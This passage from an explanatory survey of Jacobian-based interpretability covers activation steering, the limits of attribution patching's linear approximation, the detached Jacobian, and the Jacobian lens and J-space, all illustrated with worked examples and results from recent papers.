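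The effective dimension can be small even when many directions affect the prediction, because the formula gives more weight to large eigenvalues. For example, if one eigenvalue is 10 and a hundred others are 0.1 each, the hundred weak directions account for half of the total sensitivity, but the effective dimension is only about 4.

The concept directions differed in how much they used the sensitive subspace. Differences of means had 90 percent more capacity than random directions and 26 percent more than the probes. A probe is trained only to separate the two sets of texts, which it can do with information that the later layers barely use.

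#### When one factor is low

A position can have high capacity but low alignment, as in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Shafran and Geva added a direction for "green" at each position in turn and measured its effect on the probability of "green" at the end. The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, alignment was 0.88 and the first-order effect of adding the direction was 3.2 times as large. Responsiveness did not contribute to this difference because the output was the same in each case.

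A larger test used 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. The researchers added concept directions at the last position or one of the seven before it, then measured the change in the concept's probability at the end of the passage. They kept only the cases in the top or bottom quarter for each of the three factors, which gave eight combinations of high and low values.

When all three factors were high, adding a concept's direction made its words more likely. Low capacity alone reduced this effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the words less likely. When all three factors were low, the effect was close to zero.

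The three-way product is an algebraic identity, so for tiny steps a low factor must reduce the effect. The experiment adds evidence that ordinary steering steps follow the same pattern. It also suggests that low factors are common, since exactly one of the three was low in 26 to 31 percent of the retained cases. The 84 and 95 percent figures depend on how much each factor varies between its top and bottom quarters, so they don't show that responsiveness is more important than capacity in general.

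The product can also help decide which positions to steer. During text generation, Shafran and Geva steered only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect. This improved a combined score for concept expression and fluency in 19 of 20 settings, by 44 percent on average, compared with steering the same number of random positions. Steering the positions with the lowest predicted effect reduced the score by 15.5 percent.

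Responsiveness limits what any direction can do. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5 percent. The same was true of random directions, which suggests that the limit comes from the context. However, the threshold is generous, because 2.5 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary is more than 1,200 tokens, which for most texts would include nearly every plausible next word.

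#### The best direction changes with the context

Suppose that a researcher wants the direction that raises a concept's probability most for a given KL divergence. The solution is

$$v^* \propto (G + \lambda I)^{-1} J^\top F\, r$$

The last part, $J^\top F r$, is the gradient of the concept's probability. The inverse turns it away from directions that strongly change the rest of the prediction, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable where $G$ is nearly zero.

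Shafran and Geva computed $v^*$ for the same concept in eight neutral texts. In early layers the directions from different texts were almost perpendicular. They grew more alike with depth, but in most of the models their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.2.

Low similarity alone would be weak evidence, because two vectors can differ mainly in components that hardly affect the output. Shafran and Geva therefore also tested each direction in the other contexts. In early layers, a direction from another context had less than a tenth of the alignment of the context's own best direction. In later layers, it had at most 40 percent. A single vector for a concept is therefore a compromise between contexts and may work poorly in any given one.

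### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva used capacity to build better steering vectors. They averaged $G$ over the training texts, counting effects on the current prediction and up to seven later ones, and kept the 128 leading eigenvectors. They then trained a linear probe as before, but projected its weights onto the span of these eigenvectors after every training step. This probe, which they call a causal probe, can use only information along directions to which the output is sensitive on average.

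The median steering score rose by 118 percent for Gemma, 57 percent for Qwen, 23 percent for Mistral and 17 percent for Llama. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The sensitive subspace therefore contained most of what the original probes had learned. Restricting the probes to this subspace removed components that helped detection but did little for steering.

Causal probes gained less over other methods, often performing about as well as the difference of means, which requires no Jacobian and no training. Another language model judged both parts of the steering score, concept expression and fluency. The experiment is better evidence about why ordinary probes steer poorly than about the best way to steer. It also shows that many contexts share some sensitive directions, since an average of $G$ would otherwise be useless.

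### Steering with the output's geometry

A metric is a rule for measuring the size of small changes. The KL divergence gives a metric for predictions, and $G$ translates that metric to activations, or "pulls it back". Several papers from 2026 used this idea to choose how to steer.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with ordinary steering. A probe $\beta$ measures a concept by assigning a score $\beta \cdot h$ to an activation $h$. Steering methods often add $\beta$ to the activation to change that concept. This would be the best step if all steps of equal length disturbed the prediction equally.

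Their alternative, dual steering, works on the final activation, which the unembedding turns directly into logits. It repeatedly solves

$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(w)\,\Delta h = \varepsilon \beta$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_p(w)$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current probabilities and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Park and colleagues proved that, among activations with the same probe score, the endpoint of this path has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction. If the concept separates cleanly from everything else, it also disturbs the unrelated parts of the prediction least.

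In one example, the goal was to steer Gemma-3-4B from base verbs to third-person forms as it continued a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", whereas adding the probe also gave a large share to the unrelated token "to" during the shift. Dual steering's advantage depends on the direction, since ordinary steering also kept unrelated probabilities fairly stable for several concepts when the direction was a difference of mean activations.

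Park and colleagues left the middle layers, where most steering takes place, to future work. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, reached them with the Jacobian. If $q$ is the gradient of a concept score with respect to a middle-layer activation, the cheapest step that raises the score by $\rho$ is

$$\Delta h = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1} q}\, G^{-1} q$$

with a small constant added to $G$ so that the inverse exists. Suppose that the score rises equally fast along two axes, $q = (1, 1)$, but the prediction is far more sensitive to the first, with 100 and 1 on the diagonal of $G$ and zeros elsewhere. To raise the score by 1, ordinary steering takes the step $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a predicted KL divergence of 12.6. The formula gives $(0.01, 0.99)$, at a predicted divergence of 0.5. (The first prediction is far too large to trust as a number, but the ratio shows the size of the potential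 saving.)

Wang and colleagues tested this on three verb changes: "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". They compared methods at the same level of success and measured side effects by the KL divergence over unrelated tokens. *FishBack* reduced this divergence relative to five existing methods, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and 1.8 to 3.6 in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

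The fairest comparison is with the same procedure with $G$ replaced by the identity matrix, since nothing else differs. The median factors in that comparison were 1.3 for GPT-2, 1.8 for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant. Sensitivity was more even across directions there, so there was less to gain from avoiding the most sensitive ones. The results also may not carry over to a concept like honesty, because verb endings come in matched pairs of tokens that make side effects unusually easy to define.

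In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) questioned whether steering should follow a straight line. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days form a loop. When they steered along a straight line between two days, which cuts across the middle of the loop, the model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbors. When they steered along a curve fitted through the averages, the probability moved smoothly from each day to the next.

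They then measured how much the predictions differed from those the model makes without intervention. The total difference was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of predictions and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This match was somewhat easier to achieve because they limited the search to 32 dimensions of the space they had used to fit the curve. For people's ages, the match was looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

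In their theory, this search finds the shortest path under a metric of the same form as $G$, with the probabilities of the seven days in place of those of the whole vocabulary. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of many small steps, each measured with the Jacobian at that point. A single Jacobian gives only the first step, because both $J$ and $p$ change as the activation moves.

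## How far can the linear approximation be trusted?

In the two-token model at $h = (1, 0.5)$, the gradient of $z_A - z_B$ is $(1, -1)$. The Jacobian therefore predicts that raising $h_2$ by 1.5 will take the logit difference from 0.5 to −1, making B the likelier token. The difference actually ends at +2, so the derivative gives the wrong sign for the change over the whole step, even though it is exact at the starting point. The difference falls to 0 as $h_2$ approaches 1, as predicted, but then the ReLU switches on and the slope changes from −1 to +2 for the rest of the step.

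### The Taylor remainder

For an output $y$ that is a single number with gradient $g$, Taylor's theorem splits the change into

$$\Delta y = g \cdot \Delta h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta h^\top H\,\Delta h + r$$

The first term is the linear approximation, and the other two terms are its error. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how fast the gradient changes. The remainder $r$ contains everything above second order. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L$ along the step, then $|r| \le L\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^3/6$.

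Doubling the step doubles the first-order effect, but it quadruples the Hessian term and multiplies the bound on $r$ by eight. The error therefore tends to grow faster than the predicted effect as the step gets larger.

The bound assumes a smooth function. In the two-token example, the Hessian and all higher derivatives are zero at the starting point, so they cannot reveal the kink at $h_2 = 1$. Most current models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish, which bend gradually. Their second and higher derivatives provide some evidence of the bend, but can be very small far from it.

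Most evidence about the size of the error in language models comes from attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch without running it. The estimate is $g \cdot (h' - h)$, where $h'$ is the activation from the other text. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* because two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every activation in the model at once. Running a separate patch for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) at each position of a 100-token prompt in the largest GPT-2 would take about 30,000 times as much computation.

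Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the linear estimate's error to the layers above the patch. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output as a function of that neuron. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent, far worse than no correction. We therefore can't judge an estimate's reliability by looking only at the component we want to change. When more layers remain above the patch, the change also passes through more nonlinear functions.

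### Where a transformer is nonlinear

Nanda lists five nonlinear steps in a transformer: the softmax in attention, the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, the MLP's activation function, the normalization and the final softmax. The linear approximation is least accurate when one of these functions is saturated (almost flat) at the current activation but not at the new one.

**Saturated attention.** An attention head computes a score for each earlier position from the current position's query vector and the earlier position's key vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose one weight is 0.001. Its derivative with respect to its own score is also about 0.001, so under the linear approximation, raising the score by 10 increases the weight to about 0.011. It actually rises to about 0.96. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight $\alpha$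 becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 in this case.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this problem made attribution patching miss many important queries and keys in the open model Pythia-12B. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

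**Gated units.** The MLPs in many current models multiply two quantities that both depend on the activation. If a step changes them from $a$ and $b$ to $a + \Delta a$ and $b + \Delta b$, their product changes by

$$b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

The first-order estimate of the change in the product $ab$ leaves out the term $\Delta a\,\Delta b$. If $a$ and $b$ both start at zero, it predicts no change, however large the product becomes. Nanda describes a similar problem in attention, where a head may need one piece of information in the query and another in the key. A gradient measures the effect of changing each while the other is held fixed, so it omits the additional effect of changing both together.

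**Normalization.** Normalization rescales every vector to a standard size, so stretching a vector has no effect and the derivative along the vector's own direction is zero. This makes the linear approximation inaccurate when a patch replaces most of the vector. For example, going from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ changes the normalized vector by $(-1, 1)$, but the derivative predicts a change of $(0, 1)$, which adds the new content without removing the old.

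Nanda thought that layer normalization was a major reason why attribution patching worked badly on the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small until it could run without normalization. Attribution patching on the residual stream did not become significantly more accurate, so normalization can't be the main cause, at least in that model.

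Small errors in the linear approximation can greatly distort an activation's estimated total effect when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises a logit by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.01 when the true total is 0.10. Kramár and colleagues found two neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects, and attribution patching had badly underestimated both neurons' effects.

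GradDrop addresses this cancellation by running one backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution each time, and then averaging the sizes of the estimates. Blocking one of the two routes stops them from cancelling, but the extra passes take more compute. Cancellation also tends to be specific to one pair of prompts, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many pairs.

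### How well gradients predict real interventions

Nanda's first tests used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the model should predict "Mary". The estimates were close to the measured effects for attention heads and most layers' outputs, but poor for the first MLP and the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more of the vector.

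Later results on the size of the estimates were less encouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large. In the worst cases, the output changed quickly at first and then leveled off as the activation moved towards its new value.

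Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits (the parts of a model responsible for a task) better overall than an established method that used real patching. Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that attribution patching located important components more efficiently than any other approximation they tried. They recommend using it as a filter, then checking the highest-ranked components with real patching. This check catches overestimates, but an important component ranked near the bottom may never be checked.

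Zhang and Wang measured errors for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of the true effects. It was 15 to 22 percent on sentences like the one about John and Mary, and 42 to 69 percent on factual questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the factual questions, because their second prompt contained a random token, while the other task only swapped names.

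Such errors can change a ranking. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

A linear approximation that works well in one model may work poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$, which was not statistically significant. The gradient predicted that changing a direction word in the instructions for $\pi_{0.5}$ would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the measured effect was negative. For other changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and too small in later ones. If accuracy depended only on how many layers remained,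 we would expect the estimates to be better in later layers.

Sometimes the error is mostly in the size of the predicted effects. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) used a small model trained on sequences from a simple random process. The gradient predicted the effects of steps of size 5 well, but overestimated the effects of steps of size 8 because the response had begun to saturate. Multiplying every estimate by one number, fitted to a few real interventions, reduced the error, though this can't fix estimates that have the wrong sign or are ranked in the wrong order.

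### Flat regions around real activations

Step size also matters because the outputs of trained models seem to change little under small perturbations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed for much of the way and then changed sharply. Models with random weights did not show this pattern, and the transitions became sharper with training and model size. A path between two prompts typically had only one sharp transition, even though hundreds or thousands of MLP gates switched on or off along it. The flat regions are therefore much larger than the regions in which every gate keeps its state.

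A Jacobian taken inside such a region measures how quickly the model's output changes there, but not how far away the region's edge is. It would therefore rank a direction low if it had little effect at the starting point, even though that direction could have a large effect after a longer step. Picozzi reported very accurate predictions of KL divergence for small steps, which is compatible with this.

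Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where the edge of the plateau lies in different directions. In six models from different families, they rotated an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, and recorded how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. They measured this late because earlier work had found that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the change and the measurement. The "plateau-breaking angle" is the smallest rotation at which the residual stream's movement passes a threshold.

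Directions for concepts such as wealth and gender left the plateau sooner than random directions did. A mixture of two concept directions had to go further than either one alone. To describe this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim modeled the response as a function of

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot \Delta h|^p$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate concept directions and the $w_i$ their weights. With $p = 2$ this is a quadratic form, which is all that a single Jacobian can produce. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would then reach the edge at the same angle as each of them. They found $p \approx 2.3$ for concept directions and about 2 for random ones.

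The difference is systematic but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to go only about 5 percent further. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the difference as a sign that the model corrects errors, suppressing interference between concepts while preserving the concepts themselves. For someone using a Jacobian, the plateau's existence matters more than its exact shape, because it means a sensitivity measured at one point can badly understate the effect of a normal steering step.

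### Following the path of the intervention

The obvious way to account for a changing slope is to measure it at several places. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the old activation to the new one:

$$\Delta y = \Delta h \cdot \int_0^1 g(h + t\,\Delta h)\,dt$$

This formula is exact. In the two-token example, the slope is −1 for the first third of the path and +2 for the rest, so the average slope is 1. Multiplying this by the step of 1.5 gives the correct change of 1.5, from 0.5 to 2.

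In practice the integral becomes a sum over $T$ points. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends taking the gradient at the middle of each segment. For smooth functions, the error then shrinks as $1/T^2$, compared with $1/T$ for the same number of gradients taken at the segments' endpoints. Even one midpoint can help a lot. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that at the position where its models produced the answer, estimates from midpoint gradients were close to the measured effects of patching.

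Zhang and Wang instead added the Hessian term from Taylor's theorem. Automatic differentiation can compute $H\,\Delta h$ without building $H$, by differentiating $g \cdot \Delta h$ with a second backward pass. When the step is too long for one correction, it can go in $K$ shorter pieces, each with its own gradient and Hessian term. The bound on the error then falls with $1/K^2$. Some of their results, in percent:

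| Model and task | Gradient only | One Hessian correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

A single Hessian correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M, because the step was so long that the correction overshot. Adding the third-order term also failed. Higher derivatives at the starting point improve the approximation only if the Taylor series stays close to the function over the whole step.

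Curvature doesn't easily explain the results in the second and third rows. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but for Pythia-410M the error stayed between 17 and 19 percent when Zhang and Wang increased the number from 10 to about 40. Either the output changes extremely abruptly along the path, or the estimates and measurements differ in some other way.

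The Hessian term can also help identify unreliable linear estimates. Zhang and Wang divided its size by the size of the first-order effect and flagged any component with a ratio above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that bad. In the two-token example, the ratio would be zero, so the test would miss the error.

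These methods take a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, because every head needs its own path. A Hessian correction takes about three times as long as a backward pass. Patching a single component takes only one forward pass and has no approximation error, so it is better to run the intervention for one known change. Derivatives are worth computing when one pass covers many components or directions.

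Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combined the two approaches. They noticed that on a given prompt, the errors of attribution patching tend to have the same sign. They therefore patched a small, representative sample of neurons, took the median error, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They used the remaining measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimated effects. With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this method reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates.

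The sample used to calculate the shift has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts had mixed results for the same reason. They reduced the error in a component's average effect by 75 to 79 percent on factual questions, but increased it by 52 percent for one model on the names task.

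#### Searching at a finite distance

All of these methods start from a known change. Deep causal transcoding searches for unknown directions that have a large effect at a chosen step size $R$. It approximates the average change in a later layer, $\Delta(R\theta)$, with a small network:

$$\Delta(R\theta) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\sigma(v_i \cdot \theta)\,u_i$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector of length 1 added to an earlier layer, each $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the change it produces, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength. If $\sigma$ is linear, the best fit with perpendicular directions is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. If $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$, the fit depends on derivatives of every order. Those derivatives add up to the full effect of a step of size $R$, so the algorithm can run the model with a step of that size instead of computing them separately.

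In tests, the exponential version found the most useful steering vectors and the linear version found the least useful. However, the exponential version is not guaranteed to recover the model's true directions. The user also has to choose $R$, and the results apply to steps of about that size.

#### Higher-order terms as a way of taking a model apart

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, used higher-order Taylor expansions to rewrite a model as a sum of separate paths from input to output, plus a remainder. Their method, Jet Expansions, replaces each layer with a weighted combination of jets, which are Taylor series cut off after a chosen order. The logit lens is a special case of this method.

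Raising the order of the expansion does not generally make the remainder vanish, because the method centers a jet on each layer's contribution to the residual stream, which may be far from the sum of those contributions. Networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU have an exact first-order expansion, but only if the expansion's weights may depend on the input, in effect encoding which side of the kink the sum falls on. Chen and colleagues therefore present the expansion as a way to rewrite a computation, not to minimize error. The computation required also grows quickly with depth, since separating every path in a model with $L$ layers produces $2^L$ paths.

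### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Another approach is to hold the nonlinear parts fixed at their current values and differentiate the rest. Nanda suggested treating the scale factor in normalization as a constant. Attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through a model's internal features, also fix the attention weights. With both fixed, an attention block is linear because it only moves and adds vectors.

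Whether freezing the attention weights is harmless depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that 90 percent of the effect of patching a whole activation remained when the attention weights could not change. But when interventions swapped only a learned part of the activation, their unintended effects ran largely through the attention weights at the final position, so a method that freezes attention would miss those effects.

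Layerwise relevance propagation instead changes the backward pass, sending the output's score down through the layers using rules designed to be more stable than the raw gradient. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses such rules to choose which neurons to change, citing evidence that they predict the effects of patching in transformers better than raw gradients do. But modified gradients are not always an improvement. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, which alters how the gradient passes through softmax and normalization. For individual heads, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, though GIM was designed for finding circuits, where the aim is to rank connections.

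#### Golden's detached Jacobian

Freezing can make a linear description of one output exact. In 2025 Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used the fact that each operation in many open models has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input. For attention, $A(x)$ contains the attention weights. For normalization it is the scale factor, and for the activation function Swish, which is $x$ times a sigmoid, it is the sigmoid. Golden told the software to treat every $A(x)$ as a constant during the backward pass. The result is the detached Jacobian $J^+$, with one matrix for each input token, and

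$$y = \sum_i J^+_i\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y$ the final vector before the unembedding.

For models with up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error of this equation was below $10^{-13}$. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$ with less precise number formats, so the remaining error is due to rounding. The ordinary Jacobian does not come close to reproducing the output in this way.

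But exactness at one input is a weak requirement. For any nonzero vectors $x$ and $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x \rVert^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$ and contains no information about the model. $J^+$ is more interesting because Golden built it from the attention weights and gates that the model actually used. It shows how the tokens combined to produce the output if we take those weights and gates as given. It doesn't show how the weights and gates would respond to a change in the input, because it leaves out their derivatives.

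Swish alone shows the difference. At $x = 2$, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Increasing $x$ to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109.

| | Slope at $x = 2$ | Slope times 2 | Predicted change for a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 1.091 | 2.18 | 0.109 |
| Detached derivative | 0.881 | 1.76 | 0.088 |

The detached derivative reproduces the output and gets the change wrong by about a fifth. The ordinary derivative does the reverse.

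A matrix that reproduces the logits and predicts small changes can still fail on a larger step. In the two-token model at $h = (1, 0.5)$, the ordinary Jacobian times $h$ gives the exact logits, $(2, 1.5)$, and the Jacobian also predicts small changes exactly, but it gets the sign wrong when $h_2$ rises by 1.5. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input used to compute it, not at nearby inputs. The earlier version of the paper called the models "locally linear", while the later one uses the more accurate term "pointwise linear".

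## How does the Jacobian lens turn sensitivities into words?

Golden's detached Jacobian reproduces a model's output exactly, but only for one input. The Jacobian lens is approximate, but it uses the same matrix at each layer for any text. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. They argue that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to turn a direction into a word with the way the model uses that direction in that prompt. They average Jacobians over many texts to isolate the general tendency.

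### The algorithm

To fit the lens for layer $\ell$:

1. Run the model on a prompt of 128 tokens and store the residual stream at every position.
2. For each position $t$ and each position $t'$ that is the same or later, take the Jacobian of the final residual stream at $t'$ with respect to the layer-$\ell$ residual stream at $t$.
3. Average these Jacobians over positions, and then over 1,000 prompts from text that resembles the model's training data.

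The result is a square matrix with as many rows as the residual stream has dimensions:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\;\underset{t \le t'}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\;\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer.

To read an activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and treat the product as if it were the final residual stream:

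$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Sorting the vocabulary by these scores gives the readout. Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For this model, they used the penultimate layer's residual stream as the target, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The pseudocode differs slightly from the formula because it sends a gradient back from all target positions at once, which gives the sum over later positions instead of the average. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to Mamba, a family of recurrent models, defines the lens with this sum. For prompts of equal length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalization removes. For example, a 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs of positions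 with $t' \ge t$, so the summed version is 64.5 times the average over pairs.

The two-token model shows what averaging does to a readout. Its Jacobian has a 0 in the top right corner when the ReLU is off and a 3 when it is on. If the ReLU is on in a third of all contexts, the average is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by $h = (1, 0.5)$ gives scores of 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B, whereas the actual logits are 2 and 1.5. The extra 0.5 in A's score comes from $h_2$, which doesn't affect A's logit here but would affect it in a third of other contexts.

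A Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. This is gradient times activation again, with an average gradient instead of the one for the current context. Each score estimates how much the activation would contribute to a token's logit under average conditions. The softmax makes the scores add up to 1, but they are not the probabilities that the model will output those words.

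### Lens vectors

Each token $c$ has a lens vector $v_c$, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Ignoring the final normalization, $v_c$ is the average gradient of the token's logit. A small push along $v_c$ therefore raises that logit more, on average over contexts and later positions, than a push of the same length in any other direction.

Rescaling the vector to a standard size doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but the normalization's learned gain can, and omitting it distorted the analysis of Gemma-4-31B. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses lens vectors to pass information between AI agents, therefore builds the gain into each row of the unembedding before applying the Jacobian. The vocabulary can then be ranked by the dot products $v_c \cdot h$. *J-Comm* also scales every lens vector to length 1, which removes the advantage that tokens with long lens vectors have in the ordinary readout.

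A researcher interested in only one concept can compute one dot product and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues used this dot product, or sometimes cosine similarity, to test whether a concept was present above some threshold.

The same calculation works for a direction that is not an activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by the dot products of their lens vectors with a direction, and lists the highest and lowest scorers. The lowest-scoring tokens are informative here because a model can also be steered backward along the direction, which favors those tokens.

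### "Count to five and introspect deeply"

Gurnee and colleagues gave this instruction to Sonnet 4.5, which answered by counting to five. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In general, the readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, a range they call the workspace, the readouts contain concepts that need not match the input or the next word.

For the counting prompt, the readouts in this range included words for the task, such as "counting", and for the model's progress through it, such as "halfway" and "done". The words "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the token the model was about to produce replaced these words.

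"Halfway" and "done" are the most informative entries because they appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The words about introspection could partly be associations with the word "introspect". Gurnee and colleagues also chose which tokens to track through the layers, so the example is better evidence of what the lens can reveal than of how often it does so.

The choice of layer matters a great deal when taking a single readout. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, follows these findings and reads every model two thirds of the way through its layers, for example at layer 40 of 60.

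### The J-space

A ranked list often contains near-duplicates. Suppose that three lens vectors of length 1 are

$$v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0, 0), \quad v_{\text{spiders}} = (0.8, 0.6, 0), \quad v_{\text{legs}} = (0, 0, 1)$$

and the activation is $h = (3, 0, 1)$. The dot products are 3, 2.4 and 1, so "spiders" comes second, even though the activation is exactly three times the vector for "spider" plus the vector for "legs".

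Sparse decomposition looks for such a sum. It approximates the activation by

$$h \approx \sum_{c \in S} a_c\,v_c, \qquad a_c \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so Gurnee and colleagues used gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time. It picks the lens vector that best matches the part of the activation not yet explained, adjusts the weights of all the vectors chosen so far by a step that reduces the error, subtracts the new approximation, and repeats. In the example, it first picks "spider" with a weight of 3. What remains is $(0, 0, 1)$, which has a dot product of 0 with "spiders" and 1 with "legs", so it picks "legs" next. Because the method never tries all the sets, it can miss the best one.

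The J-space at a layer is the set of all points that such a sum can reach exactly. Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ to at most 25. Without a limit on the number of vectors, any activation could typically be written as a combination of lens vectors in infinitely many ways, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions and they typically span the whole residual stream. For example, in a plane with vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, the point $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two, 1.41 times the third, or any mixture of these. If only one vector is allowed, the only way to reach the point is to use the third.

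For each choice of $k$ tokens, the sums of their lens vectors with nonnegative weights form a cone with its tip at the origin. The J-space is the union of all these cones. Despite its name, it is not a vector space, because adding two points that each combine 25 lens vectors can give a point that requires 50.

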